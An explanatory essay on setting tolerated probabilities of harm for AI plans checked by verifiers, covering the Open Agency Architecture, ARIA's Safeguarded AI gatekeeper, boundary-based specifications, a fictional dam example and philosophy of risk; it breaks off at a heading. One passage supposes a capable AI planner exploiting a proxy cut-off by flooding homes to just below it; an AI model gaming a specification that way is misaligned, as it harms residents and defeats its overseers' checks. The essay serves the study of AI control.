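# Setting tolerated probabilities of boundary violation in probabilistically verified AI plans

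## How guaranteed-safe designs certify a bound on risk

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. An AI system proposes a plan, either a single course of action or a policy for choosing actions as events unfold. A separate program, the verifier, checks the plan using a world model, which describes mathematically how the plan's actions change the world, and a safety specification, which states formally which effects are acceptable and with what probability. The plan may go ahead only if the verifier can prove that the chance of an unacceptable effect stays within a stated limit; otherwise, people carry on as they were.

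The verifier outputs a certified bound, which is an upper bound on the probability of harm according to the world model. This bound must not exceed the tolerated probability, or limit. A better model or proof can lower the certified bound, but neither determines how much risk people living below a dam should accept, so the limit has to be set on other grounds.

### Boundaries and the Open Agency Architecture

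In December 2022, David Dalrymple (davidad), a software engineer who later ran a British research programme on the same idea, sketched an early design of this type in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He looked for a formal property that would limit the worst outcomes and secure a baseline of good ones, such as everyone keeping at least their previous standard of living. This is a narrower goal than writing down everything that people value and having a machine pursue it. He compared the approach to law, where increasingly formal bright lines around the plainly bad things seem to have reduced bad things overall.

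His candidate for that property rests on boundaries, an idea that the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had been working on. Critch defines a boundary as a membrane in a broad sense, a layer that separates a living system, physically or cognitively, from its surroundings. Examples include skin, the walls of a home and the border of a country. The separation is supposed to exist in the world, not just as a social norm or an arbitrary rule, and its location is not purely a matter of the living system's own opinion. Others should not cross a boundary without consent, and a boundary violation is an event in which a plan does so.

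Critch came to the idea of boundaries through bargaining theory, where the outcome of a negotiation depends on what each side can fall back on if the talks fail. A fallback is useful only if the other side cannot interfere with it. For many people, that protected fallback is their home.

Boundaries are attractive for a safety specification because they allow it to leave so much out. Dalrymple has compared the approach to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels but does not require a theory of music. The drawback is that the rule does not cover some terrible things. Violence and pandemics cross a person's boundary from outside, but a cancer grows within it, so a system built only to preserve boundaries probably could not work on curing it.

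The draft turns this hope into what davidad calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duty and permission). Any finite stretch of simulated history in the world model can be scored on a set of features that people can understand, where each score is zero at best and negative otherwise. The hypothesis is that some set of such features meets two conditions. Scores near zero give reasonable confidence of a high probability of existential safety, which is roughly the survival of humanity, and existing science offers the means to bring the scores to zero with high probability. This is clear enough as a conjecture to investigate, but a rule for approving plans would also need to specify how near to zero the scores must be, how much confidence is required, and how high the probabilities must be.

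In the rest of the architecture, AI services that davidad calls modellers build the world model, and humans review its pieces much as programmers review one another's code. Other AI services, called elicitors, help stakeholders (the people or groups whose interests a plan affects) express what they want in the model's formal language. Some elicitors are adversarial and search for histories that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would still hate, which exposes what the stakeholders forgot to write down. A training process then finds policies that do well under various weightings of the wishes, while a verified simulator repeatedly supplies it with ways the current policy could go wrong.

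The bargaining solver then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks one where no alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If the choice requires a lottery, the solver uses a publicly verifiable source of random numbers. The stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen in the world without it. They make the final decision on whether the policy is ready to deploy, either by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

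This scheme doesn't set a single risk threshold that a plan must meet. Tolerance for risk is instead spread across the stakeholders' formally stated preferences, the weightings, and people's reasons for voting yes. In March 2024 davidad added a note at the head of the draft, calling it "largely outdated" by the programme thesis he had since written for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The thesis does include such a threshold, though it gives a symbol rather than a number.

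### The formal definition and its open edge

Dalrymple also worked with a large group of computer scientists on a definition wide enough to cover many versions of the idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, state it informally in the main text and formally in Appendix A. The formal version starts from a set A of actions, a set S of states that the world can be in and a set O of observations. A policy π chooses actions in the light of past observations and actions. Write Π for the set of all policies, M for the set of all world models, Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) for the set of subsets of X. The three components are then functions:

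- world model, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
- safety specification, ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]
- verifier, V: Π × M → P([0, 1])

The P in the first line takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, whereas an ordinary probabilistic model returns only one. Such a set is called a credal set, and modellers use one when the evidence does not justify any single distribution. For example, a hydrologist may be sure that the chance of a storm on a given day lies between 1% and 2% but have no grounds for preferring any value in that range. She would have to pick one value in a conventional model, but with a credal set she can keep the whole range. Any guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set. In the terms of davidad's draft, this combines Bayesian risk, where one can put a number on the chances, with Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot.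 A model with a single precise distribution is a special case.

The specification gives each pairing of a policy with a world model a value between 0 and 1. Here the natural value is the highest probability of a boundary violation under any distribution in the credal set. The verifier computes or estimates that value. Its output is a set of numbers because a proof may establish only a range, and Dalrymple and colleagues also allow verifiers that never finish but keep producing more accurate estimates. A guaranteed-safe AI system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier whose output "lies in some permissible set".

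The permissible set determines how much risk is tolerated. Suppose that ψ measures the probability of a violation, and that anyone who accepts a plan would also accept an otherwise identical plan with a lower probability. Then the permissible set must be an interval from 0 to some number p, which is the tolerated probability. The definition allows any p, whether one in a billion or one half, so a plan with an even chance of flooding a town would formally count as guaranteed safe if the permissible set extended to one half.

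Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately suggest a way to find p without giving it a value. Their informal definition requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible, because a bound proved in an incomplete model may not hold in the real world.

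Not every guarantee requires a tolerated probability p above zero. The strongest kind is a proof that the system will satisfy its specification for all inputs, relative to the model. A weaker kind is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the weakest of the three is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the true value with more computing time. When the model includes real randomness, as it does with weather or worn machinery, absolute proof is usually impossible, and someone has to set a limit on the probability of a violation.

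### The rule with p%

The ARIA thesis brings the limit into the open. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets his preferred rule beside two existing ways of deciding whether to release an AI model. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model and estimate how often it answers unsafely; if the rate is at most p%, the developer ships it. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developer ships if they find nothing. Dalrymple would rather have this:

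The system is deployed if the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p% for every initial condition C in a family I.

A trajectory here is the history that unfolds once the system is operating in its environment, so this rule concerns events in the world, whereas an evaluation concerns what a model writes in reply to a question. The rule for evaluations also uses p%, but it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. This rule must hold for every starting condition in the infinite family I, and the plan fails if even one of them gives too high a probability of a boundary violation.

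Observation could hardly replace such a proof when p is small. To be 95% confident from observation alone that a dam floods homes in fewer than one season in 10,000, an engineer would need about 30,000 seasons without a flood, all under the same conditions.

Dalrymple uses the term "gatekeeper" for the safeguard that enforces the rule. AI models of roughly human ability help experts draft the world model and the specification, and humans audit every change to either. Another AI, possibly far more capable than any person, searches for a proof that the proposed system meets the specification and presents it as a certificate. A formally verified checker then inspects the certificate. A bad proof fails this check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. In the thesis's diagram of this workflow, collective deliberation feeds a dialogue about risks and benefits, and the results are used to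 revise the specification. People therefore set p, which is a fixed input to the checker.

In a sample specification, Dalrymple requires a probability of less than 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, that someone is harmed under the AI controller who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. He offers it to show what a specification might look like, so the figure should not be read as a recommendation.

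### An invented example: one dam, three plans

In this fictional example, an AI system proposes three plans, A, B and C, for running a dam through the flood season, which lasts 100 days and comes once a year. The stakeholders are the farms, the town below the dam and the city. A violation is a release of water that floods occupied homes. If no plan is approved, the dam keeps its current operating rules, which count as zero on each stakeholder's scale of gains.

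| Plan | Gain to farms | Gain to town | Gain to city | Yearly risk to town | Yearly risk to farms and to city, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The risks in the table are certified bounds. The town bears all the additional risk of B and C. It also gains from both, though less than the farms do, and the city does best under B.

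The bound for the town under plan B comes from a short calculation. Homes flood only if three things coincide on the same day: a severe storm arrives, the water-level sensor fails, and the dam then overflows. The modellers know the daily chance of a storm only as a range, from 0.01 to 0.02, and this range is their credal set. The sensor fails with probability 0.005 on any day, storm or no storm. Given a storm and a failed sensor, the chance of an overflow is 0.01. The verifier has to take the worst distribution in the set, which is the one with the most storms:

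0.02 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000 a day.

At the other end of the range the answer would be half that, but the guarantee can't be based on the lower figure. Over 100 days the daily chances add up to at most 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 for the season. This sum is a valid upper bound no matter how one day's weather depends on the day before, because adding the daily chances never understates the total. If the days were independent, the exact worst case would be almost the same, at 0.000099995.

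The width of the credal set matters much more. If the modellers had known nothing about storms, the range would run from 0 to 1, and the worst case would be 1 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000 a day and 1 in 200 a season. The certified bound would rise fiftyfold, even though Plan B would be no more dangerous than before. A commenter on davidad's draft observed that much of the proposal depends on the width of this set. It has to be wide enough that a plan with a hidden danger fails under at least one of its distributions, and narrow enough that some reasonable plan passes under all of them.

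Given these bounds, the choice of p determines which plans pass. If the limit for each stakeholder is 1 in 1,000 a year, all three pass. At 1 in 10,000 (p = 0.01 in Dalrymple's percentage form), C fails and B just passes. At 1 in 100,000, only A passes. At 1 in 10 million, none passes and the dam keeps its present rules. The river, the sensor and the proofs are the same in all four cases. B is so close to the limit at 1 in 10,000 that the result depends on how the rule is worded. If the risk must be "at most" the limit, B passes. If it must be "less than" the limit, as in Dalrymple's sample specification, a verifier that simply adds up the daily risks would reject B, while one that could also prove the days independent would accept it.

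### What became of the programme

ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to show that a gatekeeper could work in practice in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The original plan had three technical areas: producing the modelling language, specifications and proof checker; training AI systems to work with them; and using the result in a real organisation.

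ARIA dropped the middle one. Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that most of the abilities he had meant to pay a dedicated team to develop would soon arrive by default. Close to the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked about stopping the selection immediately, and Dalrymple quickly agreed. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit beyond assurance for the control of physical systems to include verifying software and hardware and auditing systems with many AI agents. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple had in mind a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids and water systems now depend.

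ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple, after almost three years in charge, had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. He is now a technical advisor. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann says the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit because of the pace of AI progress. She also considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its work will end at the close of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's funding at £59 million, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, which would include a dam, but existing projects in that area will continue to their scheduled end.

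Much of the new work may never need a tolerated probability. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory either succeeds or fails, so the permitted chance of error is zero relative to the model of the machine. Setting a tolerated probability becomes a problem again when the model includes rivers and ageing sensors, and Ammann does intend to extend the work to such systems. Her list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations, and her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. She lists choosing acceptable risk levels as one of the programme's open problems. She thinks stakeholders need ways to deliberate over this choice, and the programme is also interested in bargaining methods that can combine their preferences when information about their attitudes to risk is incomplete.

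## Defining the violation whose probability is limited

A limit of "at most 1 in 10,000" is incomplete until someone defines the violation it applies to. The definition requires five choices: how large an intrusion must be to count, whose boundary matters, how long a period to cover, whether to limit the risk from the whole plan or the risk to each person, and which baseline to compare the plan with. The dam example included all five choices. It counted only floods in occupied homes, over one season, with a separate risk for each group of stakeholders and no comparison to the present operating rules. Different choices would have changed the certified bounds for the same three plans.

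### How large an intrusion counts

A commenter on an online forum about boundaries asked how much of a toxin one person can feed another before it becomes a boundary violation. The commenter gave the examples of carbon dioxide in someone's breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol, but could not think of a single rule for all such cases. If any amount counts, every plan that puts two people in the same room has a violation probability of 1, so no such plan can meet a lower limit.

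Critch's formal definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes crossing a matter of degree. It rests on the Markov blanket, a term from statistics for a set of variables that screens one part of a system from the rest. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A lamp, for example, affects a person's brain by way of the eyes, which belong to the blanket. Critch divides the world at each time step t into the environment E, the interior or "viscera" V, and a boundary with two parts. The environment mostly controls the passive part P (perceptions), and the viscera mostly control the active part A (actions). He then defines infiltration as

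Agg over t of I( V at t+1, A at t+1 ; E at t | V, A, P at t )

Here I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the present state of the environment would help predict the system's next interior state and next action if the interior and the whole boundary were already known. It is zero when all outside influence arrives through the passive boundary. Agg combines the values from each time step, for example by taking their average or maximum.

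Actual boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's post, defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, but concedes that airborne viruses get in whatever people do. Even a simulated boundary can fail to screen the inside from the outside completely. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports an experiment on a computer model of reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow and divide rather like cells. Neither the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge nor their concentration along it screened the inside from the outside. A surrounding band about as thick as the spot's radius did, but diffusion produces the same effect around any region, with or without a spot. Chemical spots are very different from people, and the experiment covers only a few ways of drawing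 the blanket. Still, even in a simulation whose equations are all known, a claim that two regions are "approximately separate" needs a number for how separate they are.

Critch's measure can't supply the event that a verifier needs, at least not directly. Mutual information describes a whole distribution of histories, so it doesn't pick out the particular histories in which a violation took place. The choice of Agg matters too: one catastrophic minute almost disappears in a yearly average, while under a maximum nothing else counts. For a dam, modellers would more likely choose a physical quantity, such as the depth of water in a living room, and a cut-off. Suppose that plan B has these risks in one season:

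| What counts as a violation | Chance under plan B | Result at a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any water in a garden | 1 in 50 | Fails |
| Water over the doorstep of an occupied home | 1 in 10,000 | Just passes |
| A metre of water in an occupied home | 1 in 400,000 | Passes easily |

The plan is the same in every row, so someone who wants plan B approved can argue for a higher cut-off instead of a higher limit, which may well attract less attention.

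A single cut-off has another weakness when a capable AI system does the planning. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in. With the cut-off at a metre, a planner looking for the largest gain to the farms might put 90 centimetres of water in every house each spring with zero probability of a violation. Several cut-offs, each with its own limit, would make this harder, but there would be more numbers to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one version, the societal risk curve, which sets a yearly frequency for adverse events of each magnitude.

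Even a large boundary crossing may not be a violation if the affected party consents. Critch's example is a pair of single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each crosses the other's boundary, but Alex does not violate Bailey's if Bailey's own decision-making keeps working and leads Bailey to open up. Surgery on a consenting patient is the human equivalent. The world model therefore has to represent who has agreed to what, as well as physical facts such as water depth.

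### Whose boundary counts

A specification needs to list the boundaries it protects. If it protected every living system equally, down to single cells, washing one's hands would count as a violation because it kills bacteria. Human bodies are easy to include. The edges of a person's property or a town's jurisdiction depend on local law and custom, and some cases have no agreed answer, such as when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own. One practical option is to adopt the boundaries that the law already protects. Modellers then don't have to settle these disputes, but the specification will also omit whatever the law leaves out.

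Leaving a harm out of the definition of a violation can lower the certified bound. The definition for the dam covers only occupied homes, so a plan could divert floodwater onto fields or empty holiday cottages and still have a very low probability of violation, partly because the owners' losses don't count as violations.

### The limit as a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, as one language for writing safety specifications. Hansson and Jonsson introduced it in 1994 for reasoning about systems that involve both time and chance. In PCTL the limit looks like this:

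P≤p [ F≤T violation ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- "violation" is a label that is true or false in each state of the world model. The size cut-off, the list of protected people and the conditions for consent all go into its definition.
- F is short for "finally" and means "at some point from now on".
- ≤T restricts this to the next T time steps.
- The square brackets enclose the condition on a history, here that a violation happens by time T.
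- P≤p means that the histories meeting this condition have a total probability of at most p.

For the dam, with steps of one day, P≤0.0001 [F≤100 flooded] means the chance of the town flooding within the next 100 days is at most 1 in 10,000. As before, this must hold for every distribution in the credal set.

The period T can decide whether a plan passes, but it is easy to leave out in conversation. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, plan B passes if T is one day and fails if T is the whole season. The formula also excludes anything that happens after T, so a plan could pass even if it kept the town dry this season by overloading a spillway that gave way the following year. F also does not distinguish a history with one flood from a history with six.

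"Someone's home floods this year" and "this person's home floods this year" are different events, and PCTL makes the difference visible. Give each resident i a separate label, violation(i). A limit on the plan as a whole puts all the residents inside one formula:

P≤p [ F≤T ( violation(1) or violation(2) or … or violation(n) ) ]

A limit on individual risk, the probability that one given person suffers a violation, needs a separate formula for every resident:

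P≤p [ F≤T violation(i) ], for each i from 1 to n

Suppose that the town has 5,000 residents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flooded, which is within the limit. If any flood always floods the whole town, the chance that at least one resident is flooded is also 1 in 10,000. But if the residents' risks are independent, as they might be with 5,000 separate basement pumps, that chance is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

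A limit on the whole plan is stricter. It keeps every individual risk at or below p but becomes harder to meet as the population grows. For example, 5,000 independent risks would each have to be about 1 in 50 million to keep the combined risk within 1 in 10,000. The sample specification in Dalrymple's ARIA thesis uses this stricter kind of limit, because it covers the probability that "someone" is harmed. The two limits can also distribute risk very differently, which is a separate question of fairness.

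### Compared with what

Suppose the dam's present rules give the town a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, and a new plan would cut this to 1 in 1,000. The limit is an absolute 1 in 10,000, meaning it applies to the plan's risk regardless of the existing risk, so the plan is rejected. The old rules stay in place at a hundred times the permitted risk because the limit was never applied to them. Over a thousand years, the old rules would cause about ten floods, while the rejected plan would cause about one.

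A counterfactual baseline avoids this by comparing the plan with what would have happened without it. There are two ways to make the comparison, and they can give different results.

The simpler way is to subtract one probability from the other. Here 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, so the plan lowers the risk and passes any limit on the increase. The other way is to use the probability of a flood that would not otherwise have occurred, as Dalrymple's sample specification does for harm. The two totals don't determine that probability. If the new plan floods the town only in storms that would also have flooded it under the old rules, the probability is zero. If it floods the town only in other storms, perhaps because it keeps the reservoir fuller in spring, the probability is the full 1 in 1,000. If one in five of its floods would not have occurred under the old rules, the probability is 1 in 5,000,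 and the plan fails at a limit of 1 in 10,000 even though it makes flooding ten times less likely.

To calculate the second quantity, the world model has to simulate the same storm under both sets of rules. The PCTL formula above describes one policy at a time, so it can't express this comparison, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that contain causal counterfactual queries.

davidad's Open Agency draft uses both baselines in turn. It requires the chosen features all to score near zero in absolute terms, but a footnote calls this a simplification. For a fixed period after deployment, while the AI agent builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effect of its own actions on the features would count. After that, the absolute standard applies. He doesn't explain this exception, but the world on the first day would contain plenty of violence and disease that the agent had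 not caused and could not yet stop, and if all of it counted, hardly any policy could score near zero. Somebody has to choose the length of the period, because if it never ended, harms that the agent didn't cause but had become able to prevent would never count.

The counterfactual baseline has faults too. It would allow a plan that raised the town's risk from 100 in 10,000 to 101 in 10,000, and each later plan could add the same increase again. It also requires a definition of "what would have happened anyway". If the dam is deteriorating, its risk under the old rules will be higher in ten years than it is today, so a plan could lower the risk relative to that future level and still leave it higher than it is now.

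A mixed rule would handle the case above by approving a plan if it either meets the absolute limit or lowers the risk for every person it affects. The second condition covers every person because a plan might reduce the town's risk to 1 in 1,000 by sending the water to a farm that used to be safe.

### Why the limit cannot be zero

Setting p to zero would avoid the argument over how much risk to tolerate, but no plan for the dam, not even plan A, would pass. In the formula, p = 0 requires the histories containing a violation to have zero probability, and there is always some chance of a severe storm on the day the sensor fails. Keeping the present rules would also fail this test, as would sending a lorry with spare parts through the town, because it might hit someone.

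Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with rights. If people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, then driving, cooking and most other ordinary activities violate someone's rights. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem" and examines two replies. The first is that imposing a risk below some threshold violates no right. The second is that rights are not absolute, so a person may sometimes infringe one and owe compensation.

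Much of this debate goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. Nozick starts from natural rights, which people have whether or not a government grants them, and pictures them as a boundary around each person. He sees the appeal of forbidding every crossing the victim has not agreed to, but argues that punishing all such crossings, including accidents, would itself make life insecure, because people who meant well could still be punished.

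Nozick has more trouble with actions that only might cross a boundary. He asks how small the probability of a rights violation must be before imposing that risk is no longer a violation itself. He considers a cut-off that falls as the harm gets worse, so that an action violates someone's rights if the expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, reaches some fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value can be no higher than one cent. A 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance of a $10 million loss has an expected harm of one cent, so it would also be a violation, and almost everything would again be forbidden.

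Nozick suspects that the problem lies partly in the question. If someone starts with a continuous scale of probabilities and asks where to draw a line, every position except 0 and 1 is almost bound to look arbitrary. A better theory might start from other considerations. It could then arrive at a line that makes sense on those grounds, or it could use no line and forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He admits that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory of either kind. His examples suggest that such a theory would have to take account of an activity's value. Society allows mining and railways but bans forced Russian roulette because it isn't valuable enough, even if the gun has so many empty chambers that the risk to a passer-by is no greater.

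Without a line, Nozick is left with three ways to treat a risky action:

1. Prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if it harms nobody.
2. Permit it, provided that those whose boundaries it actually crosses receive compensation.
3. Permit it, provided that everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation, harmed or not.

The second and third options can each produce the other's result. Suppose a flood would cost each household in the town $200,000 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 a year, which the farms might pay each household under the third option. The households could put that money into a pool that pays out in full after a flood, as under the second option. Conversely, someone who would be compensated only if harmed can sell that claim in advance for cash. This works to some extent even for death, where the claim would go to the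 person's estate. Nozick thinks the third option is the fairest, but that calculating and paying compensation for every small risk would be enormously expensive.

Nozick also discusses a cheaper alternative from Charles Fried, in which people agree to let one another impose "normal" risks because each gains the same freedom. He objects that some people never benefit from this exchange, such as children who die from these risks before they are old enough to impose any.

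A gatekeeper with a limit of p applies the first option to plans above the limit. The rule does not specify what anyone owes to the people who bear the remaining risk from plans below the limit, and a town could reasonably insist on the second or third option before agreeing to any p.

### Is imposing a risk already a violation?

The third option makes most sense if exposing people to a risk is itself a way of crossing their boundaries. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends a closely related claim, the Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. To avoid ruling out almost all action, he denies that rights are absolute. Suppose someone urgently needs a drug to survive, and the only supply belongs to somebody who is away on holiday. Taking the drug is permissible, but the owner still has a right to it, which is why the taker owes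 compensation. McCarthy borrows this argument from Judith Jarvis Thomson, along with her idea that whether someone may infringe a right depends on weighing the good that infringing it does against the burden on the right's holder.

McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-tenth chance of a ten-unit harm weighs the same as a certain harm of one unit. Small risks need only a small benefit to justify them, and larger risks need more. For some risks, such as exposing a person to intense radiation, no amount of good would ordinarily be enough.

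According to McCarthy, Thomson rejects the Risk Thesis. Driving past someone might impose a 1 in 10 million risk of death, and it seems odd to call that an infringement of the person's rights. She also considers and rejects a High-Risk Thesis, on which only high risks infringe rights. McCarthy has no objection to trivial infringements. He thinks a line between high and low risks would be hard to draw and unnecessary, since the sliding scale already permits the drive.

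McCarthy's best argument concerns Smith, who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. Suppose the line between high and low risks falls between these two figures. Under the High-Risk Thesis, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. But pouring it into the river can be expected to kill one person, which is 100,000 times the expected deaths from the pond, and if the million risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is about 63%. McCarthy cautiously concludes that small infringements add up across people. He acknowledges that philosophers have no settled theory of how rights aggregate, but the example is a serious warning against relying on a per-person limit alone.

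Another of McCarthy's cases is harder for any limit based on probability to handle. A man's Sunday drive imposes a 1 in a million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. Suppose the man would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet and a million chambers. The risk to Jones is the same, but most people would forbid only the roulette. McCarthy thinks this may be because intention matters as well as risk. A certified bound would be the same in both cases, so a specification that treats them differently needs some condition besides p.

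John Oberdiek goes further than McCarthy and holds that a risk can itself be a harm. As Rowe explains in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Oberdiek thinks people need enough safe options to plan their own lives, and that imposing a risk can remove some of those options. He compares this to laying traps where someone might walk. The walker has fewer safe paths even if he never learns of the traps or steps on one. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, likewise argues that the harm of exposure remains even after it becomes clear that no injury will follow.

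Rowe disagrees, and so does Anthony Sebok, who writes in a Jotwell review that he finds the link between risk and lost autonomy unconvincing. One problem is that Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, so finding old rainfall records could reduce the harm to the town without changing the dam, the weather or the number of floods. That is hard to accept if harm is something that happens to the residents, but less strange if the complaint is about how the dam's operators treated them.

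What a limit of 1 in 10,000 means depends on how this dispute is resolved. If only the resulting flood is a violation, p is the highest permitted chance of wronging someone, and nobody has been wronged if the plan finishes without a flood. Under the High-Risk Thesis, with the threshold set at p, exposing someone to a risk wrongs them once that risk reaches p, and the operators owe nothing to people whose risk is lower.

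If imposing the risk is already a violation, carrying out any approved plan with a risk above zero is certain to involve one. "Violation" in the PCTL formula must therefore still mean an actual flood, or the probability would be 1 and no such plan would pass. The limit p would become the largest risk that the plan's benefits can justify imposing. McCarthy's sliding scale gives no single value for that, because a plan that saves lives may impose more risk than one that only raises farm incomes. His view also implies a duty that a certificate can't fulfil. Anyone who imposes a risk should first seek the consent of those who will bear it, unless finding and asking them would be too burdensome. Dam operators can identify these people more easily than motorists, who can't ask everyone they might pass, because the operators know which town lies below the dam.

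## Deriving a number from evidence and precedent

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and factories have defended numerical risk limits for decades, and people setting a limit for an AI system's plans can borrow their methods. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these industries and identifies three main ways to set an acceptable risk: inferring it from risks that people already take, copying another industry's figure, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied a figure, but someone had to derive the original. The methods for deriving one use different kinds of evidence and can give very different answers.

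### Inferring a limit from behaviour

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to infer a limit from people's behaviour. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it relies on what people do rather than what they say. Starr estimated the death rate for a range of activities and the dollar value of each to the people involved, then plotted one against the other. A planner who knew the benefit of a new technology could then read off the risk that society would probably tolerate.

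Starr drew three conclusions from the plots. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. And acceptable risk seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he later proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, which he equated with the risks people normally accept in routine living.

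Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that they did not support the cube law. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, although miners would earn something for the work even if it were safe. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary labour, risk rose in proportion to the remaining pay. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to plot. Without that point, the best-fitting power was about six.

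The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, which left little support for a constant thousandfold gap between them. Some of the inputs were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that people tolerate more risk when they can control or avoid it, but doubted that anyone could put a reliable number on the difference. They also noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results.

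Better accident statistics still wouldn't show whether people accept a risk or run it because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it. According to *Risk within reason*, society also overreacts to some unlikely but dramatic dangers and makes too little effort to reduce voluntary ones such as driving and diet. A limit inferred from behaviour would reproduce any such mistakes.

### Asking people

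Another way to find an acceptable level of risk is to ask people, as Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues did in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), a direct response to Starr. They had 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, judge the benefits and present risks of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged how much safer each one would have to be before its risk was acceptable, or how much riskier it could become while remaining acceptable.

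This method yields an adjustment factor. If the people below a dam now face a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year and typically say it should be ten times safer, the limit is 1 in 1,000. In the Oregon study, participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has already settled on levels it accepts. They saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefit. But the risks they called acceptable rose with the benefits, so Starr may have been describing how people think risk should relate to benefit.

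Seventy-six members of one civic organisation are a poor sample of a country, and a different sample could give a different factor. A larger survey would help with that, but the question would still be hard to answer. Few people have a settled view on whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 is the right chance of a flood, so their answers may depend on how the interviewer words the question. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the psychological and political research and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

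Public demands can also have little to do with probability. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the British authorities proposed licensing companies that run caving, climbing and watersports. They said in their consultation paper that deaths had been rare and that licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear plants. The public still wanted licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of how it makes decisions, attributes this demand to the very high standard of care that society expects of anyone in charge of young people, which a survey about acceptable death rates would not have captured.

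### Pricing the risk

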